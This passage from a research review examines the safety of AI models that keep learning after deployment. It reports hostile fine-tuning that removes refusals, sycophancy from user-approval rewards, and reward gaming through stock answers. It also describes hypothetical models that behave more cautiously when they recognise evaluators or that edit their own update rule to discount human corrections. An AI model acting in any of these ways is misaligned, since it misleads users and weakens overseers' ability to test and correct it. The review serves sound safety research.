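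Each model answered every request ten times. The main measure is the share of requests for which a language model judge found at least one harmful answer among the ten. This standard is strict, because a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of giving at least one in ten independent tries.

With LoRA updates, the average share rose from 4% to 17%, or from two of the 50 requests to eight or nine. However, the 17% averages each model's highest result from runs of one, two, five and ten gradient steps. Picking the highest of several noisy results raises the average even if training has no effect, and an operator would normally use one step count. The table gives the average at each step count, calculated from the team's results for individual models. It also covers two kinds of hostile update, called A and B here, in which an attacker supplies training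 data.

| Gradient steps | Request only | Hostile update A | Hostile update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Highest for each model | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Training on the request alone did the most damage after one step and less after ten. The team mostly used smaller step sizes in the longer runs, so the column doesn't show the effect of continuing to train at the same step size. They had also tuned these settings for hostile update B, so an operator who tuned them for accuracy might see more harm or less.

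The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B went from 2% to 38% after one step, and Llama 3 8B from 2% to 22% after two. Gemma 7B started at 10% and scored lower in every LoRA run, but reached 18% after a single step that updated all its weights. Of the two largest models, Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%. Each score is based on 50 requests, so the rise from 4% to 8% is only two more requests and could easily be chance. The team did not tune the settings separately for these two models, so their resistance may be due more to the settings than to their size.

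Harmful answers also clustered on certain requests. After one step, 17.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers were harmful. If every request had been equally likely to get a harmful answer, about 86% would have produced at least one in ten tries, but only 38% did. The update made the model comply repeatedly with some requests and left its refusals of most others intact. A short test after an update could miss the requests that the model had started to comply with.

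Antonelli and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other sets of requests. On 100 requests covering ten kinds of misuse, the average rose from 4.7% to 23.3%, again taking each model's highest result. On 48 requests about drugs, explosives and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it rose from 30% to 52%. Qwen3 32B rose from 10.4% to 25% on this second set, so its resistance on the first 50 requests did not extend to all requests. Qwen3 8B rose from 18.8% to 85.4% after one step, then fell to zero after five.

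After two steps of training on the request, the seven models' average refusal rate on 100 harmless requests also fell, from 14.6% to 9.7%. The models had become more willing to answer in general, which some users would regard as an improvement.

Antonelli and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b through Tinker, the commercial training service. Training on the request alone produced no harmful answers from either model after five or ten steps. This is only mildly reassuring, because on the team's own machines Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers reached only 2% at those step counts, compared with 16% after one step. The team adds that attacks with fewer than five steps also failed on Tinker, but gives no figures.

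### Broken answers that look harmful

Several gradient steps on one short text can also break a model. It may repeat a phrase endlessly, or say it will help and then stop. Such answers contain nothing dangerous, but they often begin in an agreeable tone, and a judge that relies on tone will count them as harmful.

To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers from their own experiments to 300 that people had already labelled. The judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The paper describes this 13-point drop as the amount by which judges can overstate an attack's success. But the drop is a loss of accuracy on a test set in which one answer in seven was broken. The overstatement in a real experiment depends on how many answers break.

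The team added a second judge that checks whether an answer is coherent and has real content. The rates in the table count only harmful answers that pass this check, so broken answers do not inflate them. However, this also makes a model that training has broken look safe. Some of the low rates after five or ten steps, including Qwen3 8B's drop to zero, may reflect damaged answers rather than restored refusals.

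### Updates that an attacker controls

The headline averages for hostile updates, 95% and 93%, also use each model's highest result, but that choice matters much less here, since the averages at a fixed five steps are still 94.9% and 89.4%. Larger models were not much more resistant. Llama 3 70B reached 94%, Qwen3 32B reached 96%, and, through the commercial service, gpt-oss-120b reached 100% with one kind of update and 98% with the other.

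Antonelli and colleagues also tested whether the weight change itself was responsible. They put the hostile examples from update A into the context window without changing the weights. The average attack success rate was 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every request. After five gradient steps on the same examples, the average was 94.9%. This gap is evidence against treating learning in weights and learning in context as equivalent. However, the test used only open models and gave each one five examples, and other text-only attacks do succeed against frozen models, including one that reached 68% on Llama 3 8B.

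The damage spread beyond the subject of the training data. When the team trained four models on examples from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, and tested them on others, such as violence, nearly every combination exceeded 85%. Screening out training data on one dangerous subject would therefore not protect a model's refusals on that subject.

These attacks require the user to choose training data, so a service that trained only on the request would give attackers much less opportunity than a general fine-tuning service does. The reset limits the harm to the attacker's own answers. If the same update went into shared weights that nobody reset, the attacker could weaken refusals for every user. The team proposes a detector that compares the weights before and after an update, but has not tested it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

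### Majority-vote training

Khattar and colleagues studied a setting closer to persistent learning, in which one set of weights handles a stream of mixed prompts and each update affects the answers to all of them. They trained five models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on competition mathematics, either alone or mixed with other prompts. They used majority-vote training, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before and after training, they tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

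The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks from one collection that produced a harmful answer. None of the tested jailbreaks had appeared in training.

| Model | Mathematics only | With harmless instructions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 38 | 27 → 5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 25 | 22 → 10 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 22 | 9 → 2 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 4 | 4 → 20 | 5 → 1 |
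| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |

Training on mathematics alone hardly affected the models' refusals. Results on two other jailbreak collections were similar, except in one case where harmful answers fell from 35% to 5%. Adding 50 everyday instructions made all five models 2 to 16 points less safe, while adding jailbreaks made most of them safer.

The reward at least partly explains this odd pattern. All five models refused most of these jailbreaks at the start, so refusal usually won the vote and training strengthened it. With everyday instructions, compliance won the vote, and Khattar and colleagues think the models then became more compliant in general, including with harmful requests. The second column is the most worrying for ordinary use, because a public assistant receives far more everyday instructions than jailbreaks.

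Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens whichever behaviour dominates at the start. Their data support this better for refusal than for compliance. In three cases, a model answered most of the jailbreaks in a collection before training. After training, the rate of harmful answers rose from 82% to 94% in one case, barely changed in another (90% to 88%) and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

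This probably happens because the software uses the last word of each answer as its label when counting votes, and refusals tend to end with the same word. Suppose that 47 of a model's 64 answers to a jailbreak are harmful and 17 are refusals. If 12 of the refusals end in "that" and no other final word appears more than four times, refusal wins the vote. The model then becomes safer because of a rule chosen for extracting numbers from mathematics answers. A different rule could have made the same model more dangerous, and an evaluator who knew only that the system used majority voting could not have predicted whether the model would become safer or more dangerous.

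Mixing in jailbreaks also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. Llama 3B scored 22.0% on the mathematics test before training, 31.5% after training on mathematics alone, and 18.1% when the mix included jailbreaks from the collection in the table. The team calls the loss relative to training on mathematics alone a "reasoning tax". Across five models and three collections of jailbreaks, seven of the 15 trained models were better at mathematics than before training, and eight were worse. Mixing in everyday instructions also reduced the gains in mathematics.

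In the training logs, models had begun to give stock answers. Llama 1B often wrote that a question was a classic problem with the answer 0, even when that was wrong. The reward encourages this because repeating a stock phrase is an easy way for a model to produce consistent answers.

Hostile prompts designed to exploit the reward did more harm than ordinary jailbreaks. They raised Llama 8B's rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 45% and cut its mathematics score to 3.3%. With another version of the prompts, though, the model became more harmful for about 100 steps and then returned to its original rate. A simple filter that withheld the reward from answers without a number worked against ordinary jailbreaks in the reported case, but failed against the designed prompts.

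### Fine-tuning that lasts

Well before researchers began to study test-time updates, they knew that fine-tuning could damage safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model compromises its safety "even when users do not intend to". Khattar and colleagues compare this earlier work to their own result, which used everyday instructions, because in both cases models became more harmful while learning to be more helpful. Zhixin Xie and colleagues reported in 2025 that as few as ten harmless examples can remove a model's refusals, although they chose those examples for an attack.

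A product that trains on its users' reactions repeats such fine-tuning many times, on data that nobody selected with safety in mind.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because the training data contained no examples of the wider behaviour.

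Emergent misalignment makes it hard to decide what to test after an update. If a coding assistant has trained only on code, an operator would naturally check the quality of its code, but the damage might be in its advice about health or money. Programmers sometimes accept suggestions with security flaws, so an assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could train on insecure code by accident. However, Betley and colleagues deliberately assembled their insecure examples, and a few flawed suggestions among thousands of good ones might not cause emergent misalignment.

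### Agents that train themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* studies learning in which nobody picks the training data. In one method, a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them. The researchers compared models before and after this self-training, and did the same for a 70-billion-weight model that learned from planning tasks in generated environments. Every model was less safe after training, even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

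They also tracked two seven-billion-weight models through 200 training steps, testing them every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted down throughout. No single update stood out as the cause, so a rule that rejected only updates with a large immediate effect might have let all of them through.

A computer-operating agent with seven billion weights changed more visibly. At first it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. After training on tasks built around its own failures, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

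These findings seem to conflict with those of Khattar and colleagues, whose models kept their refusals after 250 steps of training on mathematics. But Khattar and colleagues used LoRA with a very small step size, on models that had already learned to follow instructions. Several of the self-trained models started from base versions, which have not had the usual post-training and so have weaker refusals to lose. The experiments also used different sources of reward. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is too early to say whether training on harmless reasoning problems is safe.

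Extra safety training only partly reversed the decline in safety. It raised one base model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Much of the research on self-improving agents does not involve weight changes. In another experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent with frozen weights wrote down strategies from past tasks and read them before new ones. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often soon after agents began storing experiences, and that the success rate stayed high, even though every experience came from a harmless task. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that improved themselves without changing their weights completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that did not improve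 themselves. They also had more safety failures, at 32% compared with 24% of each group's 3,435 attempts. The researchers searched for sequences of tasks that caused trouble, so these failure rates probably overstate what a typical user would see.

Damage through memory can be more sudden than damage through weights, and easier to trace. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then failed abruptly by round 60. Its logs included an episode that explained the failure, in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A slow decline over 200 weight updates has no such episode to find.

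### User approval as a reward

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used model worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

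The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.6w and 0.8 + 0.9w. The candid answer has the higher total only when w is below about 0.67, so a small increase in w can make training favour the flattering answer even if users' approval of both answers stays the same.

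OpenAI put the update through all its usual tests. The automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as would be expected when the fault was that the model tried too hard to please them. OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users asking for harmful things, and no test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

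A model can pass its safety tests and still change in a way that matters for safety. The experiments with harmful requests measure refusals, but OpenAI's concerns about the sycophantic model included users' mental health and their emotional dependence on it. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own. A system that tested every small update separately could accept a series of updates with an unwanted combined effect.

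OpenAI trained and tested the new version of GPT-4o before choosing to release it, rather than letting the model learn continuously, and it still had the old version to return to. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback, a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's could have produced about 14 more checkpoints. If each had learned from users' reactions to the previous one, the flattery might have grown before anyone stopped it.

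### The spread of the goblins

A second case at OpenAI was harmless but lasted much longer. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's release, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had designed for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select, rather than to user ratings.

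The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same task without those words.

Training applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The model uses the same weights in every setting, so rewarding a habit in one can strengthen it in others. Some of the model's outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further.

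The habit did not stop as soon as OpenAI removed its source. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI saw the first clear sign in November 2025 but took months to find the cause. No evaluation score dropped, and a single goblin in an answer looked charming rather than wrong. People noticed the pattern because "goblin" is an unusual word and easy to count. A slight tendency to take the user's side in family arguments could spread in the same way, but there would be no particular word to search for.

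OpenAI could investigate because it had distinct versions to compare and records of its rewards and training data. If each user had a separate set of weights, the same habit might appear at different times in thousands of models, each with its own training history.

### Gaps in the evidence

The controlled experiments used open models, most of them small. Khattar and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion weights, and Antonelli and colleagues tested models with up to 120 billion. Hostile updates succeeded at every size tested, so there is little reason to expect that scale alone would protect a frontier model (one of the most capable available). There is much less evidence on ordinary updates. Two larger models resisted training on harmful requests in one test, but one of them did not in another, and the team had not tuned the settings for either. The two OpenAI cases involve frontier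 models, but they were large training runs that combined many changes, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of one small update.

The short length of the experiments is a bigger gap in the evidence. The longest weight-update experiments described here ran for 350 steps, and the longest experiment with frozen weights went somewhat beyond 800. A service that made one update an hour would pass 350 in about two weeks. The available data don't show whether the downward trend over 200 steps of self-training would continue, level off or reverse. The goblin habit persisted for months, but that period covered only a handful of releases, and people inspected each one.

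No experiment here followed real users who each had their own weights. The training prompts came from benchmarks or from the models themselves, and every model in a given condition saw the same kind of data. Real users would supply very different data, since one person might use a model only for spreadsheets while another might spend months confiding in it and rewarding it for agreeing. The average effect across such users could be close to zero even if a few models stopped refusing most of the requests they used to refuse.

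Memory designs that change weights while a model reads are almost untested for safety. The published experiments on TTT layers, Titans, Hope and TTT-E2E measured prediction, recall and reasoning, but not refusals. Cursor's published results also don't include figures on how Composer responds to harmful requests before and after hundreds of updates.

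## What can a test of the starting weights certify?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez argues that safety evaluations expire once a model learns from its users. His example is an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

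Barez describes how CodeBot could change over six months without anyone attacking it. It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Developers push back when it refuses, many with good reason, and it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. In that case, even repeating the original test would give a misleading result.

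Barez compares the loss of validity to a half-life, but he offers no measurements, and the experiments so far don't show a steady decay. For example, the refusals of Khattar and colleagues' models barely changed after training on mathematics alone. A result about θ₀ may therefore still be true of θ₁₀₀₀, but the test alone no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. The evaluator also needs a premise that connects the two sets of weights. That premise could be that the system always returns to θ₀, that its behaviour stays within a known distance of the original, or that its update rule provably preserves the tested property.

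### Systems that reset after every answer

In the earlier notation, a system that resets uses the weights θ' = T(θ₀, D; λ) to answer each question. The starting weights θ₀, the training procedure T and the settings λ are the same for every question, so an evaluator can treat them as one fixed system, with training as a stage of computing the answer. Given the same question and the same adaptation data D, its answers will have the same probabilities next month as today. A single evaluation can therefore remain valid as long as the operator doesn't change the system, though, as with any evaluation, the test prompts may not resemble real ones.

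Evaluators have to leave updating on during the test, with the same settings users will get. With updating off, they would be testing a different system and miss changes such as the sharp rise in harmful answers that Antonelli and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 7B after a single gradient step.

The test also has to cover the adaptation data, and how hard this is depends on where the data come from:

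- If the system builds D from the question alone, evaluators cover it by choosing a good range of questions.
- If users can supply D, the test has to include hostile training sets as well as hostile questions.
- If the system retrieves D from a database, a change to the database changes the system, even though θ₀, T and λ stay the same.
- If the system trains on a batch of questions from several people, each person's answer depends partly on what strangers asked, so evaluators have to test mixed batches.

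The argument fails if the reset is incomplete. Many training programs, for instance, keep a running average of past gradients, and if that average isn't cleared, one user's question affects the next user's update. Evaluators can check for this by asking a question, running a few hundred unrelated ones, and then repeating the first with the same random seed. On hardware that gives repeatable results, the two answers should match exactly.

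Time and money are more practical obstacles. Akyürek and colleagues needed seven minutes for each ARC puzzle. At that rate, 3,000 test questions would occupy one processor for about two weeks. A full TTT-Discover run costs $500, so one run for each of 3,000 questions would cost $1.5 million. Evaluators of expensive systems may therefore have to rely on a few trials.

The same reasoning applies to memories that change as a model reads, except that each test is a whole session instead of a single question. Evaluators would need test sessions as long as the longest the operator allows.

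### Limits on drift

For systems that keep their updates, Barez suggests drift bounds. The deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation. He doesn't specify how to measure the distance or what the limit should be. The calculations below illustrate what a drift bound could guarantee, but they are not published results.

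Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent trials on the starting weights and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

The trials must represent real use and be independent. Antonelli and colleagues found that harmful answers cluster on certain requests. If evaluators tried 300 requests ten times each, and failure depended entirely on the request, they would in effect have only 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1%.

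The next step is to measure how far the updated model has moved. KL divergence compares the probability P(y) that the updated model gives to each possible response y with the original model's probability Q(y):

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a set of prompts, the evaluator averages the divergence over the prompts.

To connect this measure to safety, sort all responses into failures and acceptable answers. Sorting discards detail, so it can only lower the divergence. If the original model fails 0.1% of the time and the updated one fails 1.2% of the time, the divergence between the sorted responses is

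0.012 × ln(0.012/0.001) + 0.988 × ln(0.988/0.999) ≈ 0.019

If whole responses diverge by 0.02 nats on the same prompts, the updated model's failure rate can therefore be at most about 1.2%. Pinsker's inequality, which is simpler and better known, limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). For 0.02 nats that is ten percentage points, which would allow a failure rate of up to 10.1%. Pinsker's limit is looser because it holds for every event, including those with probabilities near 50%, which can shift much further for the same divergence.

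The table gives both limits for a model that started with a failure rate of 0.1%.

| Divergence of whole responses | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 1.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.002 nats | 3.3% | 0.36% |
| 0.02 nats | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 nats | 31.7% | 6.3% |

These are worst cases. An update could use up the whole 0.02 nats by changing the model's tone without affecting its failure rate.

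The limit on the failure rate depends heavily on how an operator measures divergence. Swapping P and Q would raise the sharper limit from 1.2% to 2.4%. Measuring each token instead of each whole response would matter far more, because the divergences of successive tokens add up. In a 500-token response, 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats, which is enough to let the failure rate reach 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning can also move a model much further than 0.02 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a divergence of 1.26 after fine-tuning, which is 63 times as large if their figure is in nats and covers whole responses.

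Repeated updates are easier to handle with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. In the worst case, these distances add up, so 100 updates that each move the model by 0.001 can move it by 0.1 in total, and a failure rate of 0.1% can again become 10.1%. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 100 updates take about three weeks. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.001 per update only if the divergence of each update is at most 0.000002 nats, which is a very strict limit for training meant to teach the model something. An operator can avoid adding up the distances by comparing every new version with θ₀ instead of with the previous version.

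The calculation applies only to the prompts on which the divergence was measured, and the model's behavior could change by any amount on others. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the misaligned behavior appeared on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Users may also ask for different things as the model becomes more capable.

The limits are also too weak for rare catastrophic acts. A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million requests, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a weapon. To support a limit of one in a million, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow the rate to rise to about 0.29%, almost 3,000 times that limit. The operator might not detect the increase by measuring the divergence, because in practice people estimate it from a sample of responses.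 At a rate of 0.29%, a sample of 300 would have about a 40% chance of containing no dangerous responses.

### Update rules that preserve a property

Drift matters less if every update provably preserves the property that the evaluators tested, meaning that the update rule turns any weights with the property into new weights that also have it. If θ₀ has the property, then by induction the weights still have it after any number of updates.

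A network with a single weight w, which predicts w × x for an input x, shows how such a rule could work. Suppose its prediction for the input 2 has to stay between 2.5 and 3.5, which means w has to stay between 1.25 and 1.75. If w starts at 1.5 and a user supplies the input 1 with the target 4, a gradient step of size 0.1 would move w to 2.0. The rule moves it back to 1.75, the nearest permitted value, where the prediction for the input 2 is 3.5. Because the rule applies after every update, no sequence of users' examples can push that prediction out of range.

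*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. The method looks for the largest region of weights around the starting point in which a chosen score provably stays above a minimum. In the simplest version, every weight has its own lower and upper limit. To check a region, software passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers, and calculates the worst output that any weights in the region could produce. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. Any training method can then propose any update, and a projection step moves the weights back into the region if they leave it.

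The networks the team updated were small. One had two convolutional layers and a final dense layer, and learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. The team used the image classifier ResNet18 for photographs, but changed only its last layers after the first task. The language experiments used large models from companies such as OpenAI, but kept them frozen and trained one layer on their outputs to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. In these settings, the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, usually with little loss of accuracy on new ones.

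But the guarantee can restrict the weights too much for the model to learn. In one experiment with digits, a region computed without regard to later tasks left the network with 20% accuracy on the next task. Using data from that next task to decide which weights needed the most freedom raised accuracy to 73%. The operator of a public assistant could not do the same, because it would not have next month's conversations in advance. The calculated ranges also become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may be allowed almost no change.

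The proof covers an average score on one distribution of examples, and the team estimates that average from a finite sample. For a chatbot, a guaranteed refusal rate on one collection of harmful requests would not extend to a new kind of jailbreak. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the same principle earlier, pairing each change to a mathematical model of a physical system with a proof that key safety properties still hold. Engineers can state those properties precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful answer.

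In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a theorem about a different property, whether a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from limited data. A change can improve a system's immediate score but undermine later learning, a conflict they call the "utility-learning tension". Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it clearly reduces errors on separate validation data and the range of functions the system could learn stays under a fixed cap.

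Suppose the current model makes errors on 20% of the validation data, measured error rates are within two points of the true rates, and the rule requires the true rate to fall by at least one point. The new model then needs a measured error rate of 15% or lower. At worst, the old model's true rate is 18% and the new one's is 17%, still a one-point drop. If the true rate starts at 20% and no permitted model can get below 5%, the rule can accept at most 15 changes.

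The theorem applies to abstract learners, not to a model of any particular size. It assumes the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, whereas users' requests change over time and depend on the model's answers. It also assumes the system cannot weaken the gate. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only fewer prediction errors, and a model can make fewer errors while refusing fewer harmful requests.

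### Gates without a proof

An operator without a proof could use an automated test as a gate that accepts or rejects each update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines how such a gate's occasional mistakes add up over many updates. If the gate wrongly accepts 1% of harmful updates, the expected number accepted grows as it tests more of them. To keep that number below a fixed limit, the operator has to make the gate stricter as the number of updates grows, and a stricter gate also rejects more good updates.

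In one of Scrivens's calculations, the gate gives each update a score, and the average scores of safe and unsafe updates are one standard deviation apart. The budget allows one wrongly accepted update in total. Over a million updates, the best possible gate of this kind accepts about 87 good ones, and the same formula gives about nine for 100 updates. A gate that accepted only updates it could prove safe would accept 500,000 of the million if it found proofs for half of the good ones.

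Scrivens also tried a proof-based gate on GPT-2, a 124-million-weight language model from 2019, with a LoRA addition of 147,456 numbers. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates and, in theory, no unsafe ones, but that guarantee depends on estimated constants. Without the estimates, the method worked only for additions of up to 17,408 numbers. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that gates based on classifiers failed in all 18 configurations tested, which included simulated robots. The result assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the gate can observe. A much better test, in which they overlapped less, would let more good updates through.

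In general, no gate can always reach a decision and also accept every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows this by constructing a program that runs any such gate on itself and then acts so that it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A cautious gate is still possible if it rejects everything it cannot verify, which is how Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' projection method avoids the problem.

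Moser and colleagues also show that guarantees are possible again when the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a finite list, but these guarantees cover only the score that the gate measures. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, a coding service that tests only code quality could accept a series of updates that each improve the model's code but worsen its medical advice. An induction proof has the same weakness, because it shows only that the property specified in the proof is preserved.

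### Persistent updates without a limit

If a system keeps every update, with no limit on drift and no proof about its update rule, an evaluation's results apply only to the starting weights. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, copies of Llama 3B with the same starting weights and the same update rule became either more or less harmful, depending on the training data. An evaluator could not have learned from any test of the starting weights whether users would get the more harmful model or the less harmful one. A model can also be made to pass its tests before fine-tuning and misbehave afterwards.

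The way a system learns may change along with its weights. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a behavioural test of the current system does not certify the learner it becomes after modifying itself. They worry that the system could lose teachability, their term for the capacity to keep learning from people's corrections.

Their simplest example is a system that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and edits its own update rule to give corrections less weight. If each edit halved that weight, ten edits would leave corrections with about a thousandth of their original effect, but the system could still perform well at its ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a small synthetic study and don't claim to have seen it in a deployed product. Even a second test of the system's behaviour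 might miss the change. To detect it, an evaluator would have to give the system a correction and measure how much it learned.

A full evaluation after every update would remove the need to infer anything from θ₀, but would rarely be practical. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Together they would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Chan adds that models might adapt to repeated evaluations.

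Chan also raises the more hopeful possibility that, if researchers solve continual learning in the right way, a model could keep its core values stable while its other knowledge changes, much as people hold fundamental beliefs more tightly than peripheral ones. That would be an update rule that preserves a property, but no one has yet shown how to build one for a large language model.

### Is there a ceiling on what a model could learn to do?

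Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). CodeBot's limited skill at exploiting vulnerabilities is a result about capability, while its refusal to write malware is a result about propensity. Evaluators can use different methods to keep these results valid as the model learns.

Suppose evaluators also test a version of CodeBot without harmlessness training, and it tries to write working malware but fails. Because CodeBot lacks the skill, the released model would not become dangerous in this respect even if users gradually trained away its refusals. The test result would lose its value if they also taught it the skill.

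For example, Anthropic relies on safeguards to stop Mythos 5.1 from helping with known biological and chemical weapons, because the model could already do so. Its judgement that the model could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon is instead a claim about what the model can do. If a model like this kept learning from its users, and some of them were experts, that second judgement would need a new test even if the model still refused every request it had refused before.

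Evaluators also fine-tune a model before release to find out how much more capable it could become. If this raises its score from 30% to 50%, later learning could presumably raise it to at least 50% too. 50% would be the maximum only if the evaluators' data, computing power and methods were at least as effective as everything the system will encounter later.

That is unlikely for a popular product. An evaluator might collect 10,000 expert examples, while Cursor's Tab model handles that many requests in about two seconds. Almost none of those requests involve dangerous skills, but over several months even a tiny relevant share could add up to more than the evaluator had. Some of the later data will also contain discoveries made after the test.

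Training methods also improve. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, a few minutes of training per puzzle, combined with voting, more than doubled a model's score. An evaluator who had fine-tuned the same model without knowing of this method could have concluded that the model was near its limit. It is also hard for an evaluator to know which subject to train on, because improvement in one area can raise ability in others. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that including code in a model's original training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language.

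Pacchiardi and colleagues ask whether a system's capabilities could grow indefinitely and, if not, what their limit is, but they offer no measurements. They also consider the objection that fine-tuning before release already serves to map what a system might become. They agree that the aim is similar, but reply that current tests ignore information about how people will use the system, and that using it could make predictions more precise.

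Evaluators could still support a narrower claim about capability. They could run the product's own update rule for 1,000 updates on the available expert data most relevant to a dangerous skill, and the operator could agree to pause updates after 500 until the model is tested again. If the model remained well short of the skill throughout the test, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that it would not acquire the skill through ordinary learning within 500 updates. The argument depends on the evaluators having better data for teaching the skill than users are likely to supply.

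This approach works less well for behavioural tendencies, because evaluators learn little from a worst case they already know. In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, a few hostile gradient steps were enough to overcome most of the models' refusals. An evaluator who searches for the worst behaviour that training can produce will therefore find it in almost any model. For a product, evaluators need to estimate how likely ordinary use is to produce that behaviour, and for that they need realistic sequences of user data.

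## How can a system that keeps learning be tested and kept within limits?

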